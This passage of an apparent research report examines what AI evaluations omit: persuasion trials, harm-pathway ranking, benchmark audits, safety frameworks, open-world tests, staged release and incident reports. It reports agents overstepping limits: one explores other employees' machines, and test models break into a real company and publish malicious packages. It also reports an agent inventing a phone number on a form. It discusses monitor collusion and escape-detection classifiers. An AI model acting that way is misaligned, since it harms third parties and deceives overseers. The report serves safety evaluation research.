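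People don't seem to notice the errors. In the later trials described below, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Asking participants whether a model was honest is therefore a poor substitute for checking its claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of 9 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched 6,923 people with either a human persuader or a model for typed conversations. The humans could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On political issues, the results were as follows:

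| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

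The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

This makes it risky to apply the result outside text. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI on the telephone couldn't present facts as quickly, and a human voice might build more trust. The trial also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which campaigners can do in real life. But a growing share of political argument happens by text message and on social media, where the AI would keep its advantage.

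### Changing minds and changing behaviour

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion extends to behaviour. They had models encourage 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants who agreed to sign a petition had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

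Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). In the second experiment, using facts about the issue to argue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques.

The lack of correlation between the strategies' effects on opinion and on signing is uncertain, because all eight had fairly similar effects on signing and a real relationship would be hard to detect among only eight averages. But an evaluator who measured only opinions would have chosen the wrong strategy for a petition campaign. One likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A test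 of opinion can therefore miss a model's ability to get supporters to act.

The contest with human experts also included a test with real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had worked for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This is good evidence that AI can influence small decisions, but people may be much harder to persuade when they have more to lose.

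### How long the effects last

In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the later contest, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated their political opinions a second time, typically ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Straight after | 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
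| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

About 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining effect was small but statistically detectable, while the humans' remaining effect was not detectable. In the donation test, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The two follow-ups suggest that effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 15% of the effect remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if only 40% had survived each month. The studies used different models and issues, so they can't establish the exact rate. They do show that a score taken right after a conversation is a poor guide to its effect on the next election. A conversation the day before a vote would influence it much more than one the previous year.

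### From a trial to the outside world

Paying people to take part in trials probably makes the trials overstate persuasion. Outside a trial, most people would ignore a political message from a stranger. If only 2% of the people a campaign invites to chat stay long enough for the full effect, a 13-point shift among them would move the average opinion of everyone invited by only about a quarter of a point.

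Payment doesn't explain all of the attention, however. Participants in the 2025 trials could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Many people already talk to chatbots by choice, so anyone who controlled a popular chatbot, including its developer, would already have an audience.

Trials may also understate persuasion because nearly all of them measure brief contact between strangers. Suppose each conversation on a topic shifts someone's opinion by d points and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one. If every conversation works as well as the first, the total shift straight after a conversation approaches

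d / (1 − r)

If each conversation shifts a person's opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later, monthly conversations would eventually leave the person about 17 points from their original opinion after each chat, and about 7 points just before the next. People might instead grow tired of the argument, or come to trust the chatbot and become easier to persuade. Participants in the contest with experts often had several conversations, but each one within a study was on a different issue, so we can't tell from that trial which of these would happen.

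A long relationship could matter even more than repetition. After confiding in a chatbot for a year, people may accept advice from it that they would reject from a new one. The year-long surveys of Character.AI users followed such relationships, but they measured well-being, not whether the chatbot could change how users vote or spend money.

Vulnerable people are the hardest group to study. The trials recruited adults from online panels, and their average effects could hide much larger ones among people who are lonely, ill or easily confused. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used small bonuses and invented products. A researcher can ethically test whether a model persuades a healthy adult to give up a £1 bonus, but not whether it can persuade a person with dementia to give up their savings. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health,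 companionship and romance as areas that still need study.

The trials also become outdated quickly. The newest models in the contest with experts were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released several stronger ones. Those models could be more or less persuasive, because a change in training can affect persuasiveness more than a large increase in size, and only new trials with people can show which.

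## Which omissions matter most for safety?

The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, and written biology tests leave out laboratory work. Both gaps make scores harder to interpret, but only the second could lead a developer to release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test everything, so they have to decide which gaps to fill first.

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps by which a capability could lead to a specified harm. A criminal who wants to steal from a company might use a model to find a flaw in its software, write a program that exploits it, talk an employee into opening a file, move through the network and transfer the money. Standard tests cover the programming steps well but hardly cover the conversation with the employee.

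### Four criteria

Four questions help to rank an omission:

1. **Does the omitted ability lie on a pathway to severe harm?** If it doesn't, the omission may still mislead employers and economists, but it matters little for safety.
2. **How poorly do tested tasks predict it?** An evaluator loses little by skipping a task if scores on other tasks show how a model would do.
3. **Can anyone reverse the harm?** A shop can refund an overcharged customer, but nobody can undo a death.
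4. **Would other evidence arrive in time?** Monitoring and incident reports can make up for a missing test if they reveal the problem while it is still small.

The last two questions resemble criteria in the EU's Code of Practice. The part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harm that develops faster than people can respond and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that contribute to a systemic risk.

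The answers shouldn't simply be added up, because an ability that plays no part in any severe harm belongs at the bottom of the list, however badly benchmarks predict it.

### A pathway with one untested step

Suppose a harm requires five steps, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. Evaluators have tested four steps and found a 90% chance of success at each. Nobody has tested the fifth, and its chance of success, q, could be anywhere from 1% to 90%. If the steps are independent, then

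chance of completing the pathway = 0.9⁴ × q = 0.656q

The total is 0.7% if q is 1% and 59% if q is 90%. More work on the tested steps would hardly narrow this range. If better testing raised the estimated chance of success on one of them from 90% to 95%, the total would rise by only about a twentieth.

Whether the untested step decides what a developer should do depends on how much risk the developer would accept:

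| Highest acceptable chance | Does the untested step decide? |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | No, because the total is at least 0.7% |
| 5% | Yes, because the total passes 5% once q exceeds 7.6% |
| 70% | No, because the total is at most 59% |

The number of attempts matters too. If 100 people tried independently, there would be a 48% chance that at least one succeeded, even with q at 1%. Results on the four tested steps could therefore be enough to justify strict safeguards against a catastrophic harm that many people might attempt.

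The untested step matters less when a model is weak. If a model had a 30% chance of passing each of the four tested steps, its chance of completing all five would be at most about 0.8%, however well it did on the fifth. A developer with a 5% limit could have ignored the fifth step for that model, but not for a successor that reached 90% on each of the other four. An omission can therefore become more serious as scores rise, even though the test hasn't changed.

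Real steps are rarely independent. A patient, well-organised person is more likely to succeed at each step, which raises the chance of completing the whole sequence. If q is 90%, the overall chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how the steps are related. If q is 1%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 1%. In this example, not knowing q matters much more than not knowing how the steps are related.

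Evaluators can avoid assuming that steps succeed independently by measuring each step's success rate only among attempts that completed the earlier steps. This is harder than testing steps separately, because few attempts may reach the last step. However, it captures flaws that carry over, such as a sample that passed an early check but was too contaminated to use later.

A single sequence of steps can also leave out ways around an obstacle. Someone who can't complete a step may pay another person to do it or choose a different plan. A low chance of success at one step is reassuring only if the step is hard to avoid.

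### Ranking the four omissions

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. "High" means that the criterion gives a strong reason to fill the gap.

| Omitted area | Pathway to severe harm | Poor prediction | Hard to reverse | Other evidence too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | High | Medium | High | High |
| Several parties | High | High | Medium | High |
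| Influence on real people | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Slow results | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |

**Physical action** ranks first because of laboratory work, not robots. Making a biological weapon requires physical work, and an outbreak could kill people before anyone knew that a model had helped. Physical action gets only a "medium" on prediction because written tests give some information about laboratory performance, although the existing trials are too imprecise to show how much. Robots alone would get a lower rating on the first criterion because they still fail at many ordinary tasks, but they are improving quickly.

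**Several parties** comes second because groups of AI agents could collude. An agent that handles customers badly will usually cause complaints and refunds. Collusion is a greater danger when one model monitors another. Better scores on ordinary tests don't rule it out, and other evidence could come late because the monitor that should report it would be taking part.

Collusion ranks below laboratory work because its path to harm is more speculative. Models would have to be inclined to collude as well as able to, whereas people who want to cause mass harm already exist. Someone who thinks future models are likely to resist human control could reasonably reverse this order.

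**Influence on real people** comes third. Persuasion can be a step in fraud, computer intrusion or an attempt to manipulate an election. A model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. The harm is partly reversible. Most of the measured change in opinion fades within months, but an election result or a bank transfer remains after it does. Reddit caught most of the Zurich team's accounts, but outsiders may not notice manipulation in a private conversation. A developer can look for misuse of a chatbot it runs, but not of a model that someone has downloaded.

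**Slow results** rank last, mainly because the pathway to harm is less direct. A model that could plan well over years would be more dangerous if it escaped human control, but it would probably need other dangerous abilities too. Slow effects on users, such as dependence on a chatbot, could harm very many people, but there is usually some time to change course. The rating for late evidence is high almost by definition, but it is the weakest reason to rank this area higher, because a direct test would also be slow.

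These four areas are too broad for a work plan. For example, a test of whether two models hide a fault from a human reviewer would be more useful for safety than another test using a simulated airline desk, even though both involve several parties.

The ratings for other evidence also depend on reporting requirements. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If developers don't have to report an incident, regulators may not learn of it in time to make up for a missing test.

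### Comparing benchmarks with European rules

Prandi and colleagues audited benchmark questions against the Code of Practice. They first read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find out which benchmarks these companies used. They then chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions.

Experts then labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers tried three AI models on the same questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. Its agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 would be perfect. The model then labelled all 194,955 questions, with these results:

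| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Miscoordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
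| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |

The first three rows are central to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions as relevant to this risk, but 813 of them were about misalignment with human intentions. Most of those came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

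Prandi and colleagues also report that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but this figure greatly overstates coverage because it includes questions about false statements and social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, were about persuasion or deception itself.

Even the small counts may be too high. Of the 277 questions labeled as testing control of physical systems, 245 came from BBQ, a social-bias benchmark that doesn't test this ability. With nearly 195,000 questions to sort, a false-match rate of only 0.15% would produce about 290 wrong labels.

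The audit's main limitation is its choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they saw little connection with safety, although coding ability helps a model automate AI research. The six benchmarks also did not include SecureBio's biology tests, which their survey found both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. This partly explains the low count for biological and chemical knowledge.

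Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR. They reply that these aren't part of a standard public system for holding developers to account. This is a fair criticism of the public evidence, but it doesn't show that developers left these dangers untested.

A later audit by Wang and colleagues found a similar shortage of social and physical tasks in agent benchmarks, so the gap isn't limited to written exams. But the audit compared benchmarks with jobs rather than with the dangers in the Code, so it can't show whether the zeros are still accurate.

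Even when developers test for a named danger, regulators may struggle to use the results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes biological evaluations that are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most of these evaluations have also focused on a model's ordinary public release. Developers have been less consistent in covering special access programmes, which may give selected users a version with different safeguards.

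### How safety frameworks treat the omitted areas

Safety frameworks have treated persuasion quite differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) limited its tracked categories, in which OpenAI measures a model against formal thresholds, to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework also made long-range autonomy a "research category", a label for capabilities that could pose a risk of severe harm but didn't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

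According to Fortune (2025), some experts praised the changes for their clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as models that copy themselves, while others objected.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in the April 2026 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

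This threshold is hard to test because trials with small bonuses and fictitious products show only that a model can change minds when little is at stake. An evaluator still has to judge whether the model could do the same when someone's savings or an election depended on the outcome.

The 2026 revision also added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models able to hide their actions from basic oversight, but not manipulation. An independent newsletter post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the revision an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

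The EU Code is stricter about manipulation. It requires developers to always assess harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each of these four risks, a developer that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets European and Californian requirements. The framework includes harmful manipulation among its risks again, but gives it no tiers. It describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, for example against influence campaigns.

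This appears to conflict with the Code, which lets developers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks other than the four named ones. But the published framework is a summary. The Code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office the full version, which may contain more.

Developers have some reason to monitor how models are used for propaganda, because a test before release can't show who will use a model this way or how many people they will reach. But monitoring begins after people have access, so a developer that relies on it alone can't tell before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

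The documents treat the other omitted areas more alike:

| Omitted area | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on people | Named risk without tiers | Exploratory threshold | Named risk that requires tiers |
| Physical action | Part of the biological and chemical tiers | Part of the threshold for help with such weapons | Part of a named risk, and control of physical systems is a possible source of risk |
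| Several AI systems | No tier for collusion | No threshold for collusion | Collusion and conflict are possible sources of risk |
| Slow results | No tier of their own | No threshold of their own | Long-term planning is a possible source of risk |

The Code requires less of developers for its "possible sources" of risk than for its named risks. Developers must consider these sources when they identify risks, but the Code doesn't clearly require a separate test of each one. For example, a developer could assess loss of control without testing whether two models collude. Prandi and colleagues overstate the requirement when they describe the whole list as things that developers must evaluate.

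Of these omissions, physical action gets the most concrete treatment. OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological threats covers models that give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The third tier covers models that can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the full process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. A laboratory trial with novices gives direct evidence about whether a model has reached the second tier, but a written test can't settle the question.

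The Code also calls for evaluations with external validity and gives human uplift studies as an example of a suitable method. But it suggests that 20 working days or more is enough for most evaluations. The Active Site laboratory trial needed eight weeks for its sessions alone, and a study of a year's chatbot use needs far longer. A developer could follow the suggested minimum and have time only for the kinds of test that already exist.

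These documents are still changing. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

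### Are the tested areas the most dangerous ones?

Evaluators may already be testing what matters most. Cyberattacks and AI research take place largely on computers, and programs can check many of the results. If these two areas account for most of the severe risk, researchers who spend years on persuasion or laboratory trials may be neglecting the larger risks.

Recent events strongly support this argument. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model did, making Astra the first model it placed at the critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.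 No laboratory or persuasion trial has produced comparable evidence of a severe danger.

AI research could be even more important, because a model that automates it could help produce every other dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's framework reflects this concern in how strongly it recommends protecting a model's weights from theft:

| Threshold | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ |
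| Cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | 3 |
| Fully automating AI research teams | 4 |

Google DeepMind justifies the lower level for manipulation by saying that harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. But cyberattacks get the same level, so the table supports only half of the argument. The levels also depend on the cost of security and who might steal a model, so they don't rank the dangers themselves.

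The omitted areas also take a lot of work to study. The people who ran the Active Site trial could have built many cyber tests in the same time, and developers could then have run those tests on every new model.

Cyber and AI research should stay near the top of the list, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to neglect the rest, because even these areas have untested steps. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations suggests that a model can write excellent research code and still be poor at deciding what to study. Google DeepMind says that it may use evidence of its own research progress, in addition to evaluations, to judge whether a model has reached its AI research thresholds. This requires good internal data, which outsiders usually lack.

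Cyberattacks can also depend on social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving away access. The Code asks developers to protect their models against it. An evaluator who tested only technical hacking could miss the easiest way into a well-defended company. Persuasion is less necessary for some attacks when a model can break in without anyone's help, as Astra can.

Another cyber test may also change few decisions once a model has reached the critical level. The developer already knows that it needs strong safeguards, but it still has to find out whether they work. If one AI model monitors another, that depends partly on whether the two could collude. Collusion is one of the areas that evaluations omit, so the omission matters even when assessing a well-tested danger like cyberattacks.

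Testing an omitted area can also show that a risk is smaller than a developer feared. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. That is a sensible precaution, but the resulting safeguards can hinder legitimate biologists and security researchers. In the five-step example, a developer with a 5% limit would have to act as if q were above 7.6% until someone measured it. If a good trial then put q at 2%, the total would be 1.3%, and the developer could relax some of the restrictions.

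The case for testing an omitted step is strongest when the step is hard to avoid and the test result could change a decision. Laboratory work on biological weapons meets both conditions, as does collusion where AI systems guard other AI systems. Most tasks missing from the Remote Labor Index, such as tutoring and project management, meet neither condition.

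## How can evaluators cover what standard tests omit?

When standard tests leave out an ability that matters for safety, an evaluator can have an agent attempt a real task that requires it. A developer can also release a model gradually and monitor what happens, or ask experts to estimate what nobody has measured.

### Open-world evaluations

Open-world evaluations are long, realistic trials like the one in which agents wrote a web browser. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to tell one from a benchmark:

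| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other |
| Number of tasks | Many | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only during setup | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested |
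| Method of evaluation | One score across many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation doesn't need all five features. Kapoor and colleagues count the project in which agents wrote a C compiler because it was one long task that people analysed in detail, even though it ran in a sealed environment. They treat real deployments as evaluations only when someone systematically documents what the agent did. Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, took place in a real setting, but its main purpose was to fix the browser.

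### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues run open-world evaluations through a project called CRUX. In the first evaluation, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Other tests already covered programming, so the researchers were more interested in whether the agent could obtain certificates, host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

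The team used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and gave it a computer and the accounts it needed. Preparing these took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team also did two practice runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a crash in the scaffold. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

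The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so a test that recorded only whether it was published would have missed all of these problems.

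The case included a real outside party, Apple's reviewers, but they raised no substantive objections, so the researchers couldn't see how the agent would handle a rejection.

### What one success can show

The app shows that an agent could publish one under these conditions, but not how often an agent would succeed. Even an agent with a 5% success rate has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding on its only attempt, so a single success rules out only very low rates.

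An evaluator would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. At $1,000 per attempt, that would cost $29,000, and Apple's staff would have to review 29 test apps. Showing a success rate of at least 98% with the same confidence would take 149 successes in a row.

Selective reporting makes a single success even weaker evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one acceptance.

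Whether a low success rate matters depends on who bears the cost of failure. A company that needs its only app published by Friday needs a reliable agent. A spammer can keep trying, and pays on average

cost per published app = cost per attempt / success rate

At $100 per attempt and a 10% success rate, each published app would cost a spammer $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues think simple changes to the scaffold could cut their own costs about tenfold, so $100 per attempt is plausible. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers. Evidence that this kind of misuse is possible can be enough to justify preparing for it.

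### Testing agents on unpublished research

A later CRUX case tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The team gave an agent each paper's central question, and the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

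The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. It couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online. The evaluators had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more depth than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

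The agents could also ask other AI models to review their drafts. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An evaluation that tested only whether the agents could get useful criticism would not have shown that they used it poorly.

Since a better scaffold might have helped, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same problems. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone would not easily explain scores this low. The sample of only two papers is a more serious limitation, and developers have released stronger models since.

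Princeton University reports that CRUX has completed several experiments. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to test physical tasks, another area that benchmarks neglect.

### Continuing without live internet access

Some developers have removed live internet access from their internal evaluations, so those evaluations can't include tests like the app case. They can still run long projects in a sealed environment and read the logs closely, as with the C compiler. They could also adapt the research case by giving the agent a saved copy of the scientific literature.

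Newer benchmarks recreate more of an office worker's computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) turns real workflows into reproducible test environments, where the necessary information is spread across files, applications and earlier records. *Gym-Anything* (2026) turns existing software into test environments and includes 200 tasks that each require more than 200 steps. An AI system writes the tasks, which makes them much cheaper to produce than tasks written by hand, and it bases them on weaknesses in how agents handled earlier ones.

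These environments are better at testing long tasks than tasks that depend on other people. *OSWorld 2.0* requires a final state that can be scored, and *Gym-Anything* rules out tasks such as making a good presentation because "good" is subjective. A replica of the App Store would have no reviewer to reject an app for an unexpected reason unless evaluators hired people to act as reviewers, which would make runs slower and less repeatable.

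If a test needs a live service, evaluators could ask its operator for permission, block every other address and have a person approve any step that is hard to undo. They could also monitor the agent as it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such precautions would make the test less realistic, but evaluators could still observe how an outside party reacts, which a replica can't show.

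### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners and slowed some releases. The early users bring real colleagues, customers and deadlines, which are hard to put into a benchmark.

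A model's first users can be the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model could solve hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

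OpenAI then used the failures to build new evaluations and improve its monitoring. To test the new safeguards, it recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource was missing and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees.

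Turning failures from real work into tests is a good way to fill gaps that nobody predicted. These tests are easy to repeat, and the developer already knows the problems they cover can happen. But passing them doesn't show that the safeguards will catch new failures, because the safeguards may work only on the old ones.

### How much a quiet first stage proves

Suppose a developer gives a model to n people and sees no serious harm. If each person faces the same independent risk and the developer would notice every case, the 95% upper limit on the risk is roughly 3/n. The table shows what this would mean for a service that later reached 100 million people:

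| People in the first stage | Highest risk consistent with no cases | Possible cases among 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |

A larger first stage of a release gives better evidence about rare harms, but it also exposes more people before the developer knows how common those harms are. This is the main weakness of relying on monitoring to catch severe harms, since even one case may be unacceptable.

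The first users also differ from later ones, because a developer chooses partners it trusts. Their use can show whether the model makes dangerous mistakes in honest work, but it reveals little about how criminals would use the model. A month without incidents at 20 hospitals wouldn't show that the model is safe to offer to the public.

### What usage data leaves out

Usage data can show what people ask for, how long they keep using a model and whether an agent has taken a forbidden action. But like the surveys of Character.AI users, it has no comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the model.

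A developer could create a comparison group by deciding at random who gets a new model first. This would only capture effects that appear fairly quickly, because the comparison ends once everyone has access. The developer would also need people's consent to ask about their lives, because a chat log doesn't record whether someone lost their savings a month later.

Privacy limits what developers can learn even from the logs they have. Conversations may contain medical details, trade secrets or facts about people who never used the service. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software sort the conversations and publishing only totals, but then outsiders can't check whether the software sorted them correctly.

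Another difficulty is scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet during tests. Someone who read 10,000 random transcripts would almost certainly have found none of them. An automated monitor can read all 481 million, but if it wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000, people would have about 4,800 false alarms to check.

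### Incident reports

An incident report describes harm, or a near miss, after it happens. It can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone notices it.

Several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show how easily cybersecurity tests can go wrong. Claude was mistakenly connected to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation. According to Fortune (2026), one model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company wasn't part of the exercise.

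None of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July. A regulator who relied on victims to report intrusions would have heard nothing for three months, and might have concluded that none had occurred.

An outside investigation can make a developer's account more credible. Anthropic agreed to give METR access for an initial eight weeks to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This lets METR look for cases the company missed as well as check the ones it found.

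Incident reports alone can't give a failure rate. Ten reports from one developer and two from another could mean that the first has a more dangerous model, more users or better monitoring. Before anyone could compare the counts, developers would have to publish how much use they monitored and how well their monitors detect planted examples.

### Asking experts

Developers can use a risk model, which breaks a harm into steps and combines their likelihoods. Some steps are too dangerous, slow or expensive to test, and developers may have to decide on safeguards before any usage data exists. In those cases, they can ask experts to estimate the missing likelihoods.

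Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cybercrime. In their scenario, criminals send deceptive emails to employees of a large company, get into its systems, install malware and steal data or money. Their model has six parts, which combine as follows:

expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × P(access) × P(malware) × P(theft) × damage per attack

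Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues asked only about the malware step. They used Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

The experts worked through five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that criminals using this model would succeed at the malware step. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five to discuss their answers in a group, and two and a half to revise them.

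Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood it. The remaining five gave these final answers:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
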